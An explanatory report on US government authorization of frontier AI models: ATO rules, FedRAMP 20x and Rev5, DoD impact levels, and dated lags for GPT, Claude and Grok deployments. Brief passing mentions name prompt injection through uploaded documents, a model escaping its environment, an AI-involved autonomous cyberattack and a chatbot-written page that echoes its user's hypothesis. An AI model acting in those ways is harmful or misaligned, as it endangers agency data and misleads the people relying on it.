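# Speed and assurance in authorizing frontier AI models for government use

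## What an authority to operate is and what it covers

An authority to operate (ATO) is a senior official's signed decision that a US government information system may go into service and that the government accepts the remaining risk. Federal agencies need one for almost any system they run, including a service that runs on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time. The work before the signature sometimes takes months, and AI companies keep releasing new models in the meantime. Critics say the procedure leaves officials and soldiers with outdated models while the public uses better ones. Defenders reply that the time makes systems safer because someone has checked how the system protects sensitive data and a named person is accountable for the result. Whether each side is right depends on what the reviewers examine before the official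 signs.

### Who signs, and on what legal basis

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section, protection must be proportionate to the harm a breach or outage could cause, and the duty extends to systems that contractors run for the agency. Agencies must "cost-effectively reduce information security risks to an acceptable level" and test their safeguards at least once a year.

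The signature requirement comes from a government-wide policy of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), not from that section of the law. OMB is the White House office that oversees how agencies manage themselves. Its Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), requires agencies to designate senior officials to authorize each information system before it becomes operational.

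The authorizing official signs the authority to operate. OMB reserves the role for federal personnel, so a vendor or contractor cannot fill it, and the official must either oversee the system's budget or run the mission that the system supports. In principle, the person who would benefit from having a new tool sooner is therefore also accountable for any data it leaks. If the authorizing official and the agency's senior privacy official cannot agree on how to protect personal data, the head of the agency decides. When a new authorizing official takes over, the previous official's acceptance of risk does not carry over automatically. The successor reads the file and either signs again, sets new conditions or orders a fresh review.

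An official who accepts a risk judges it tolerable and takes responsibility for it, and can do so knowing that the system has weaknesses. For example, OMB requires agencies to encrypt information whose loss would do moderate or high damage. Where encryption is technically infeasible or would demonstrably interfere with the agency's work, the authorizing official may accept the risk of going without it if the chief information officer approves. The older word for this decision is "accreditation". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in nearly identical terms, and the Defense Department still uses it. The notice of the revised circular in the Federal Register (2016) described it as a move away from treating security as a compliance exercise.

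Circular A-130 does not apply to national security systems, which follow their own directives. National security systems include classified systems, weapons, intelligence tools and military command systems, but not payroll and similar office software at the same departments. The U.S. Code's *National security systems* section still makes the agency head responsible for protecting them in proportion to the potential harm. In practice, the procedures for national security systems and other government systems are similar because NIST and the defense and intelligence agencies have agreed on a common framework.

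### The seven steps, with a chatbot as the example

That framework is the Risk Management Framework (RMF), the federal procedure for classifying, authorizing and monitoring systems. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (revision 2, December 2018) divides it into seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Suppose an agency wants a chatbot that summarizes documents its staff upload. The agency writes the application itself and rents the AI model from a commercial cloud provider.

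In the *prepare* step, the agency assigns roles, identifies threats and draws the authorization boundary, the line around every component that the official will authorize. The chatbot's boundary includes its web page, its database of uploaded documents and the rented model service. It excludes the agency's staff login system, which has its own ATO, but the official approves the connection to that system. OMB gives agencies considerable freedom in drawing the boundary. The wider it is, the more the agency has to review and the less it relies on other people's approvals.

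To *categorize* the system, the agency asks what damage would follow if someone stole the information, altered it or made it unavailable. It rates each kind of damage low, moderate or high, and gives the system the highest of the three ratings. A chatbot that summarizes press releases would probably rate low. If staff may also upload personnel files, the rating rises, because OMB expects agencies to treat most personal data as moderate or high. Deciding what staff may upload can therefore add more work than any decision about the model.

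The rating determines which security controls the agency must *select*. A control is a safeguard, such as a second factor at login, encrypted storage, a log of what administrators do, or a background check on the people who run the servers. NIST publishes a starting set for each of the three ratings, and the agency tailors it and justifies its changes in writing. Engineers then *implement* the controls and document how each one works.

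In the *assess* step, assessors find out whether the controls work as intended. They might try to log in without the second factor, scan the software for known vulnerabilities, or check whether one employee can open another's uploads. NIST ties the assessment to the system's security and privacy requirements, so assessors don't have to test whether the summaries are faithful to the documents unless the agency has included that in the requirements.

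The results go into the authorization package, which the official uses to decide whether to *authorize* the system. OMB requires the package to include at least a security plan, a privacy plan, an assessment of the controls under each, and any plans of action and milestones, which list unfixed weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. For the chatbot, the official might read that the application does not yet delete old uploads on schedule, decide that the agency can accept this risk for three months, and sign the authorization.

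After the signature, the agency must *monitor* the system by recording changes, studying their effect on security, retesting controls and reporting to the official. An event or significant change that raises the risk above what the agency has agreed to tolerate can trigger reauthorization, through either a complete review or one limited to the change. Agencies with strong monitoring can replace the fixed expiry date with ongoing authorization decisions. The Defense Department has developed this idea into continuous authorization.

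### Inheritance and reciprocity

A system inherits a control when its owners rely on one that someone else builds, tests, authorizes and monitors. Without inheritance, an agency would have to inspect a cloud provider's data centers for every application it runs there, which no agency could do. The chatbot inherits the guards and locks at the data center and much of the network protection. Other controls are hybrid. For example, the provider may offer a second login factor that the agency has to switch on. Inheritance saves a great deal of time, but a flaw in a shared control reaches every system that relies on it, and the authorizing official has to weigh that risk in the decision.

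Reciprocity is one agency's acceptance of another's authorization or test evidence. The receiving agency reads the other's package and considers how old the evidence is, whether its own setup differs and how sensitive its own data are. It may ask for more protection. It still makes its own decision, because it cannot transfer that responsibility to the other agency.

Such reuse happens mainly through FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use the result. FedRAMP's rules for agencies (FedRAMP, 2026) require each agency to complete its own ATO for a system that uses a certified service. They also forbid agencies to demand additional security material from the provider, unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the program now calls its approval a "certification"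 because far too many people, in government and outside it, thought a "FedRAMP authorization" meant that risk had been accepted on behalf of the whole government.

Agencies therefore still do their own review after the shared one. In its *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs advised cloud providers to have security and privacy documents ready once they win a contract, and warned that its reviewers might ask for more during the process.

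### How sensitive the data are

Civilian agencies and the Defense Department use different scales. On the civilian scale, a FedRAMP class indicates how much security evidence a provider commits to supplying. FedRAMP warns that the class does not show how secure the service is, because some companies with excellent security stop at Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones. The classes match the old Low, Moderate and High labels only loosely, and an agency may use a Class B service in a moderate-impact system if it adds its own safeguards.

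The Defense Department's impact levels (IL) rank data by sensitivity. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the scale, which skips levels 1 and 3 because DISA folded them into the others, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. The main dividing line is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which agencies must safeguard under law or policy. Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4* (2026) gives personnel files and export-controlled technical data as examples. A FedRAMP Moderate approval carries over only to IL2, so a provider that wants to hold CUI needs a provisional authorization from DISA. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)*, this authorization spares each military organization from running its own full approval process.

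The table shows the two scales side by side. The impact level definitions come from Akamai's *What Is IL5*, Salesforce's *DoD IL2* and Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, and the older FedRAMP labels come from the program's announcement, FedRAMP (2026).

| Level | Data or systems | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Class A | Pilots, testing, public information | Entry level; replaces "FedRAMP Ready" |
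| FedRAMP Class B | Most low-impact systems | Roughly the old Low |
| FedRAMP Class C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | Roughly the old Moderate |
| FedRAMP Class D | Most unclassified systems at any impact | Roughly the old High |
| IL2 | Public data and some low-sensitivity internal data | Accepts FedRAMP Moderate |
| IL4 | CUI | Needs a DISA provisional authorization |
| IL5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | Needs a DISA provisional authorization |
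| IL6 | Classified data up to Secret | Needs dedicated infrastructure |
| Top Secret | Classified data above Secret | Outside both scales; national security rules apply |

A level beside a product's name does not by itself mean that anyone may use it. DISA's public list of cloud services has a January 2025 IL5 entry for the AI platform Ask Sage with the remark "Not Authorized for Operational Use", because the approval at that point covered only testing.

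### The layers of an AI service

The chatbot has several layers, which different organizations may own. A conventional security review covers all of them, but it examines the model more narrowly than the rest.

| Layer | What it is | What a conventional review examines |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Data centers, servers, networks, storage | Nearly everything, mostly once and through inheritance |
| Serving software | Programs that load the model, pass requests to it and return its answers | Patches, known vulnerabilities, administrators' access |
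| Model weights | The numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model responds | Where the file came from, who can copy or alter it |
| Application | The web page, the standing instructions to the model, links to other systems | Logins, permissions, logs, connections |
| User data | Uploads, questions and summaries | Sensitivity, encryption, access, retention |

When assessors review a model's weights, they can establish that nobody has tampered with the file since the developer delivered it, but not how often the model misreads a contract. In September 2026 the Defense Department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, both with IL5 accreditation, to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, which more than 1.7 million people had joined. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) notes that this accreditation, for example, concerns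 the environment and the information the tools may handle, and does not establish which model is more accurate or better suited to a task.

NIST describes the framework as "technology neutral" by design. The same procedure applies to a temperature sensor, a weapon system or a hospital device, and only the controls differ. This is largely right for the chatbot, which stores and transmits documents, because a leak from its database would do the same harm as a leak from any other. But the claim depends on information being the thing that needs protection, and a summary that omits a crucial clause can do harm without exposing any information.

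### Why a model version fits the procedure badly

NIST expects agencies to apply the RMF repeatedly as software develops, including in teams that release new code often. In practice, however, agencies authorize systems as if they stayed the same. The first ATO rests on a complete assessment of every control and expires on a fixed date unless the official has approved a move to ongoing authorization. In between, the treatment of a change depends on whether it is "significant", which OMB defines as likely to affect the system's security or privacy state. This scheme works well for software that receives small repairs every week and a major rebuild every few years.

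Installing a new model version replaces one large file. The machines, logins and data flows stay the same, and nearly every control would pass the test it passed before. But any summary an employee requests may now come out differently, usually better but sometimes worse in ways that nobody predicted, and a malicious instruction hidden in an uploaded document may succeed where it used to fail. An ordinary software upgrade comes with a list of altered functions that a reviewer can check one by one, whereas training changes the model's weights all together, and nobody can tell from the new weights which answers will change.

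The older guidance in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which the program keeps for reference during its move to the 2026 rules, shows the difficulty. Swapping a faulty component for "a better version of the exact same thing" was routine and needed no approval. Adding a model to an approved AI service, without exposing agency data to new services, needed the authorizing official's approval. Adding an AI capability that handled agency data in a different way needed both approval and more preparation. In both AI examples, the classification depends on what happens to the data and not on how the model behaves. An official who treats a new model version as a patch extends the authorization to a product whose behavior nobody at the agency has examined. Treating it as a new system means repeating the same security tests while staff wait, and the model's behavior still goes unexamined.

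## How far government models lag behind commercial ones, and why

The authorization lag is the time between a model's commercial release and its availability to government users for data of a given sensitivity. Security review may account for only part of it, because the cloud provider may not carry the model yet or the department may still be building the website its staff would use to access it. Four dates for each model are enough to distinguish most of these causes.

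### Four dates for each model

The lag begins when the developer puts the model on general sale. A cloud provider then hosts it in a government region, a group of data centers that the provider keeps separate from its commercial ones. Authorization to process data at a particular level, such as FedRAMP High or IL5, usually comes after that, though it came earlier for some services below. The lag ends when the model appears in a tool that employees use.

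The hosting gap, from commercial release to arrival in a government region, depends on business deals, engineering and chip supply. The approval gap, from hosting to authorization, is the one reviewers influence most. The delivery gap, from authorization to availability in users' tools, covers integration, licenses, contracts and any review the department does of its own system.

Hosting a model in a government cloud is easy to confuse with authorizing it for sensitive data. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs government regions called GovCloud, where customers can rent AI models through a service named Bedrock. AWS lists the models that run in GovCloud separately from those that hold FedRAMP Class D certification and IL4 or IL5 approval. A model available in GovCloud may not be cleared for personnel files.

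Approval dates are less exact than they look, because companies choose when to announce an approval. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), two of Anthropic's Claude models had approval by May 23, 2025. Anthropic's own notice, *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), came 19 days later. Microsoft waited longer to announce approval of its Azure OpenAI service. DISA granted the authorization in early February 2025, but Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) reported it in April. Measuring lags from press notices can therefore overstate them by as much as two months.

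The lags here start from the date a model went on general sale, because most commercial customers also had to wait until then. OpenAI, for example, opened a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, 2026 (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), and put them on general sale on July 9 (Polinder, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*, 2026).

### The lag in 2026

| Model | Commercial release | In a government cloud | Authorization | In the users' tool |
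|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | June 3 on AWS (90 days) | June 25 on AWS: FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 | August 31: ChatGPT Mil at IL5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 9, 2026 | August 24 on AWS (46 days); September 9 on Azure (62 days) | None mentioned in the AWS notice | August: ChatGPT Enterprise, under its existing FedRAMP authorization; "soon" for ChatGPT Mil |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026, on AWS | September 1 on AWS (same day) | None mentioned in the AWS notice | Depends on each agency's application |
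| New models in Claude for Government | Varies | When Google Cloud begins serving them | Inherited from Google Cloud | Usually within two days of release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 10, 2025, on AWS (six to ten weeks) | On AWS's FedRAMP list by May 2026 | Depends on each agency's application |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | January 15, 2026, on Azure Secret and Top Secret (under seven weeks) | DISA cleared the service for IL6 in February 2025 | Not public |

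GPT-5.4 has the fullest record. OpenAI released it on March 5, 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, and AWS (2026) announced it for GovCloud 90 days later. Most of that delay was not specific to government, because the model became generally available on Amazon's commercial Bedrock service only on June 1, two days before the GovCloud announcement, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). GovCloud was still a model behind, because Amazon had also launched GPT-5.5 for commercial customers on June 1.

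Approval came on June 25, 22 days after hosting. The notice, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), refers only to "OpenAI GPT" models, but a GovCloud newsletter from AWS (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4. Of the intervals in the table, this one looks most like pure review time, but other models in the same notice waited longer. OpenAI's GPT OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron, two families of models whose weights anyone may download, waited at least eight weeks for the same approval. Amazon had hosted both in GovCloud since April, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). All these models run on Mantle, serving software that Amazon described as new in April. Reviewers plausibly cleared the software and the models as a batch, in which case GPT-5.4 had a short wait because it joined late.

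GPT-5.6 reached government users by several routes at different speeds. Amazon put Terra, the mid-priced version, and Luna, the cheapest, in GovCloud 46 days after general sale, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Microsoft followed on September 9, 62 days after general sale, with all three versions, including the flagship Sol, according to its *Azure Government* blog. Agencies that subscribe to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organizations, got all three in August. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reported that OpenAI had added them under the product's existing FedRAMP authorization, weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous cyberattack. Those agencies waited between three and eight weeks even though the models needed no separate authorization.

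Anthropic reports the shortest lag. According to its *Model availability in Claude for Government*, new models usually reach this product, the company's edition of Claude for public agencies, on the day of commercial release or within two days. The product sends every request to Vertex AI, Google Cloud's model-hosting service, which has FedRAMP High authorization. That authorization covers the infrastructure, so each new model inherits it without a separate audit, and the remaining wait is mainly for Google to begin serving the model. The new model then appears in the menu without any action by the agency, though an agency whose policy requires notice or an opt-in can discuss that with Anthropic. The figure is Anthropic's account of its usual practice, with no dated list of launches to check it against. This route is also fast because it doesn't require anyone in government to examine a new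 model before staff can select it.

Amazon can be just as quick at hosting. It made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available to commercial customers on September 1 (AWS, 2026) and announced it for GovCloud the same day (AWS, 2026). The GovCloud notice does not mention FedRAMP or impact levels. Amazon lists approvals for each model in *Amazon Bedrock models*, where the newest Claude models in May 2026 were Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. An agency with public data might have been able to use Fable 5.1 on its release day, but an agency with CUI had to check the list first.

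According to AWS's GovCloud newsletter, the government regions were the first of Amazon's regions to offer GPT-5.4 in Kiro, the company's programming tool. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, became available to Amazon's commercial customers on September 8, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), but Amazon appears not to have added it to GovCloud by the end of October, more than seven weeks later. AWS (2026) lists the releases from the second half of October, which include Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and OpenAI's Daybreak Red, for eligible customers, but no GPT-6 model.

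### From 2023 to 2025

Approval generally took longer for earlier models. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and Amazon announced its approval eleven months later, in May 2025. The same notice covered Claude 3 Haiku, which had been on sale since March 2024, a lag of about fourteen months. GPT-5.4 reached the same approval levels on the same cloud in 112 days.

*Frontier AI models reach government faster than ever*, a web page, reports that GPT-4 took 17 months to reach FedRAMP High on Microsoft's government cloud, GPT-4 Turbo about nine and GPT-4o three, and describes this as a collapse in waiting times. A chatbot evidently wrote the page, since its conclusion confirms "the user's hypothesis". The page's date for the Claude approval matches Amazon's notice, but its Microsoft dates are best treated as unconfirmed.

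The sequence would be weak evidence that reviews got faster even if every date were right. All three OpenAI models have the same approval date, August 12, 2024, when the Azure OpenAI service reportedly received FedRAMP High. The lag falls from 17 months for GPT-4 to three for GPT-4o because GPT-4o was released later, so reviewers could have worked at the same pace throughout. The same problem applies on a smaller scale to the two Claude models that share an approval date in May 2025.

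A better comparison is between a service's first approval and the models added to it later. The first approval covers a backlog of models at once, some more than a year old. After that, the provider has a government region, the serving software and a relationship with the reviewers, so the next model has less to wait for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 arrived in GovCloud six to ten weeks after its commercial release, as AWS (2025) announced on November 10, 2025. That figure covers only the wait for hosting, so it is not comparable with the eleven months Claude 3.5 Sonnet waited for approval.

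### Secret and Top Secret networks

The one well-dated case suggests that lags are not always longest on classified networks. In February 2025, DISA authorized Azure OpenAI for IL6, the Secret level, which completed the service's approval at every level of government classification. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 arrived in the company's Secret and Top Secret clouds on January 15, 2026. OpenAI had released the model in December, so the lag was under seven weeks. GPT-5.4 later took at least twice as long to reach Amazon's unclassified government regions.

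The difference is probably that Microsoft already had an approved service in the classified clouds and added a model to it, whereas Amazon was only beginning to sell OpenAI's GPT models to commercial customers in June 2026. One model from one provider is not enough to establish a general rate. Microsoft's announcement also covers only the cloud, not the applications that run on it. How long an intelligence analyst waited for GPT-5.2 after January 15 depended on offices that do not publish the dates when models become available to analysts.

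### The ChatGPT Mil case

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with one tool, Google's Gemini. The military services adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred platform for generative AI, according to DefenseScoop, and more than 1.3 million people were using it regularly by late April 2026. For many defense employees, the lag therefore lasts until a model arrives on GenAI.mil.

OpenAI announced on February 9, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that it would deploy a custom version of ChatGPT on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. Work began that month, but the Defense Department did not give a launch date. On June 16, Mohammed Husain, who leads OpenAI's cybersecurity deployments, told a conference that he expected to go live "extremely soon", with an announcement in early July, according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026).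 ChatGPT Mil opened on August 31, 203 days after the February announcement and about eight weeks after the expected July one.

Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* contains the most detailed account of the work needed to bring a commercial model into government use. A defense official explained that CUI cannot go into a commercial model, so engineers had to build a separate environment for it. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous." The team has to find computing power, track users and the security conditions for each, compile the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask it. The work has to satisfy both DISA, which builds the environment, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, which looks for ways that attackers could break in or the model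 could get out.

Most of the tasks in that description are engineering. The NSA's search for weaknesses is clearly review, and DISA's role mixes the two, because the agency builds the environment and also sets security requirements for it. But the former official was describing the general process and gave no durations. Nextgov/FCW's phrase "months of security testing" suggests that review took a large share of the time, but the article does not separate the testing from the construction and gives no reason for the slip from early July to the end of August.

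ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work as saying that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow soon. Work on the service began in February, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, so at least the early part of the project must have concerned the environment and not that particular model. By launch day, GPT-5.4 had been commercially available for 179 days, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The Pentagon aims to field new models within 30 days of their public release.

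Amazon's dates can be combined with the Pentagon's to break down the 179-day lag only if ChatGPT Mil runs on Amazon's cloud, and OpenAI has not said whether it does. OpenAI's February announcement refers to "authorized government cloud infrastructure" without naming the provider, and Microsoft also hosts OpenAI models for the government. If ChatGPT Mil does run on Amazon's cloud, GPT-5.4 took 88 days to reach general sale in Amazon's commercial cloud, 2 more to be offered in GovCloud, 22 to be approved and 67 to be delivered on GenAI.mil. Review would then account for an eighth of the lag if only the approval gap is counted, and half if the whole delivery gap is counted as well. If ChatGPT Mil runs elsewhere, the Amazon dates show only that GPT-5.4 had IL5 approval on one cloud 67 days before most defense staff could use it on their main platform.

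The first release also lacked some of the commercial product's features. The Pentagon described it as offering chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with more features to come.

### Causes other than review

Limited computing capacity can restrict how much government customers use a model even after it becomes available to them. Amazon put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in GovCloud in November 2025 but limited how much text each customer could process. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026), the company raised the default limit 25-fold on February 12, 2026, to five million tokens a minute, implying a previous limit of about 200,000. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) The new limit matched the one in Amazon's commercial regions, so for three months GovCloud customers had a twenty-fifth of the default capacity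 of commercial customers. An agency running a small pilot might never have noticed, but one that wanted to process a large archive would have.

Demand for computing capacity is likely to grow. Husain told the June conference that the most valuable work takes more tokens and that agencies were eager for more computing power. Amazon is investing up to $50 billion in computing for the federal government, according to AWS. If capacity is the constraint, a faster security review would leave agencies waiting for computing power instead of approval.

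After every approval, the customer still has to set up access to the model, which adds some delay. AWS (2026) described the steps for Claude Opus 4.8, which reached GovCloud in the second half of June. An administrator has to accept the license in a linked commercial account, because it cannot be accepted in the government account, and a GovCloud administrator then enables the model. Someone also has to give the agency's application permission to call it. These steps can be quick, but each requires someone who has the right access and knows the model is available.

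Agencies may also stay on old models when newer ones are available. In June 2026, Azure Government still offered a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Microsoft planned to retire it on October 1 and suggested GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, as the replacement. An agency that followed this advice in October 2026 would have moved to a model almost 18 months old, although GPT-5.1 was already available on the same cloud. GPT-4.1 may have been the easier switch. Changing models means retesting the application, which gives agencies a reason to wait that is separate from the ATO.

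Price and product tiers can also leave government users with weaker models. Anthropic's default offer to federal agencies, the Lite seat, includes its Sonnet and Haiku models but not the larger Opus models, which require a Standard seat. Employees on Lite seats can therefore lack Anthropic's strongest models however quickly the company delivers them. The Terra version promised for ChatGPT Mil is also not OpenAI's flagship. Amazon says Terra matches GPT-5.5's performance at half the cost.

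Developers also set their own conditions on use. Anthropic classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", so extra policies on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever a customer uses it. Amazon and Anthropic have built safeguards that will let eligible customers keep their data in a cloud they control. A government customer may need to settle such terms before it can use the model on sensitive data, even if the model reaches government and commercial clouds at the same time.

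Contracts can cause the longest delays. The Pentagon signed an agreement to bring Grok to GenAI.mil around December 2025 and promised it for early 2026. Grok arrived at the end of August, the same day as ChatGPT, and its developer did not respond to DefenseScoop's request for comment. Claude was also on the original list, but a dispute over its use ended that plan. Anthropic insisted on terms barring the department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. Amazon had held IL4 and IL5 approval for Claude models since May 2025, so a faster security review would not have put Claude on the platform.

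## Getting an AI service authorized for the first time

An AI developer that wants federal customers can put its model on a cloud that FedRAMP has already certified, as Anthropic did with Google Cloud and Amazon, or take its own product through FedRAMP, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Enterprise. An agency can also assess a system on its own. The routes differ in who produces the security evidence, who checks it and how long the first approval takes, but each ends with an agency official signing an authorization to operate (ATO).

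### The available routes

Using a certified cloud takes the least new work, because the agency inherits most of the controls and assesses only its own application. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the new rules, the agency also has to configure the relevant security settings from the provider's guide and agree on a monitoring plan with the provider. Agencies with the most sensitive unclassified data can get frontier models this way today, because Amazon and Google already host some under approvals at the old High level. The drawbacks are that the cloud company decides when to host a new model and that the agency may have to build the chat application itself.

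The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, which runs FedRAMP, announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Under 20x, providers demonstrate their security mainly through automated checks and don't need an agency sponsor. According to FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, 20x has so far covered only services that run on infrastructure FedRAMP has already certified. A chat service on a large commercial cloud qualifies, but a developer that runs its own data centers has to wait for rules that FedRAMP plans to publish in 2027.

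The older, document-based route is Rev5, named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog of security controls. The provider describes in writing how it meets each control, and an independent assessor tests the descriptions. The 2023 lists contained 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*, though FedRAMP has since revised them. Normally an agency must first authorize the service and then sponsor it. FedRAMP (2026) accepts the application only after the sponsor has sent it a signed ATO letter. FedRAMP acknowledges that Rev5 typically forces a company to set up a public-sector organization and a separate government version of its product, but still recommends it for companies that run their own data centers or need the highest class.

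An agency's own ATO can be enough when the agency uses no outside cloud service, for example when it runs a model with downloadable weights on its own servers. The agency then controls the schedule, but it has to assess every layer, including the building that houses the servers.

Ignyte, a compliance vendor, estimated that FedRAMP 20x would cut Low and Moderate approvals from more than 18 months to about three. FedRAMP's own review took up little of the 18 months. FedRAMP (2025) put it at 30 days or less from submission to authorization. The rest must have gone into building the government version, writing the documents, testing, and finding and satisfying a sponsor, and 20x shortens or removes most of that work. FedRAMP announced the first three participants in the Moderate pilot on December 10, 2025, and approved them 86 days later. That fits the estimate, but these applicants were unusually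 well prepared because all three already held a 20x Low approval.

Cost figures are harder to find. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Type* describes 20x as the cheapest way for a service on certified infrastructure to enter the federal market, but gives no price. According to InfusionPoints' *Six New FedRAMP RFCs*, FedRAMP proposed in January 2026 to require providers to report what they pay for assessments, with possible penalties including loss of authorization.

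| Route | Main evidence | Who checks it | Usual duration | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified cloud | Security plan for the application, plus the cloud's existing package | The agency's assessors | The agency's ATO, once the cloud hosts the model | Agency staff time |
| FedRAMP 20x | Automated checks and machine-readable files | An independent assessor, then FedRAMP | About 3 months (Ignyte's estimate) | Engineers to build the checks; an assessor |
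| Rev5 | Written descriptions and tests of each control | An independent assessor, the sponsoring agency, then FedRAMP | 18 months or more (Ignyte's estimate) | Often a separate government version and a compliance team |
| Agency's own ATO | Complete package for every layer | The agency's assessors | Often months | The whole assessment, with nothing to inherit |

### How 20x works

A provider first lists its service in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the program's public catalog, and explains how agencies might use the service. It must then show that the service meets the key security indicators, short statements of results a secure service should achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists more than 40, on subjects such as user accounts, logging, suppliers and recovery from failures.

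One indicator requires the provider to persistently review whether its machines limit incoming and outgoing network traffic. A Rev5 applicant might describe its firewall in a paragraph, and an assessor might check a sample of the settings once a year. A 20x applicant might run a program every night that reads every firewall rule and raises an alarm if one is open to the whole internet, then use the record of those runs as evidence. Providers seeking Class C need at least two automated methods for each indicator, and Class D will require four. For the firewall, the second method could be to try connecting from outside and confirm that the attempt fails.

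The provider supplies much of its package as JSON, a structured text format, so an agency can load the evidence into its own compliance tools. The package must reflect checks the provider made on the service within the previous seven days. The independent assessment must be less than three months old when the provider applies, but an assessor can update an older one, up to nine months old, by reviewing only what has changed.

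FedRAMP asks assessors to check whether the provider did what it documented, and whether that produces the intended result. They are supposed to inspect the running service and question its engineers, because documents cannot prove that a safeguard works. Their findings go into the provider's package instead of a separate report, and the assessors must verify that the provider has not changed the findings' meaning. FedRAMP then reviews the package and issues the certification directly. Its *Choosing a Certification Path* calls this a "Program Certification", as opposed to one that depends on a sponsoring agency.

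Every quarter after that, the provider reports to FedRAMP and its agency customers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, the reports include accepted vulnerabilities, major changes, security incidents and the agencies that use the service directly. Agencies read the reports as part of keeping their own ATOs current, and FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) advises them to assign reviewers based on how sensitive the system is. The indicators cover the security of the hosting system, not the quality of a model's answers.

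### The Consolidated Rules and their dates

FedRAMP tested 20x in two pilots before opening it to everyone. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 submissions for Low in 2025, and FedRAMP (2026) counts 14 for Moderate the following winter. The Consolidated Rules for 2026 then combined the 20x and Rev5 requirements into one set. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives most of the dates in the table below, and Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026) gives the last date.

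| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| June 24, 2026 | FedRAMP releases the rules |
| July 6, 2026 | Providers can list services that are starting certification |
| August 3, 2026 | 20x opens for Class A |
| August 10, 2026 | Two temporary Rev5 pipelines open for providers without a sponsor |
| August 31, 2026 | 20x opens for Classes B and C |
| January 1, 2027 | The rules become mandatory for everyone, with some grace periods |
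| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| December 31, 2028 | Existing Rev5 certifications end |

Class A requires little beyond what a well-run commercial company already has. Instead of undergoing a new FedRAMP assessment, the provider can submit a recent SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial audit of how a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Once a federal customer starts using the service, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher, which requires an independent assessment.

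The temporary Rev5 pipelines are for companies that lost their sponsor or had already passed the old readiness review. When FedRAMP proposed a route without sponsors, it estimated that it might complete 40 to 50 such reviews in a year while demand for 20x grew.

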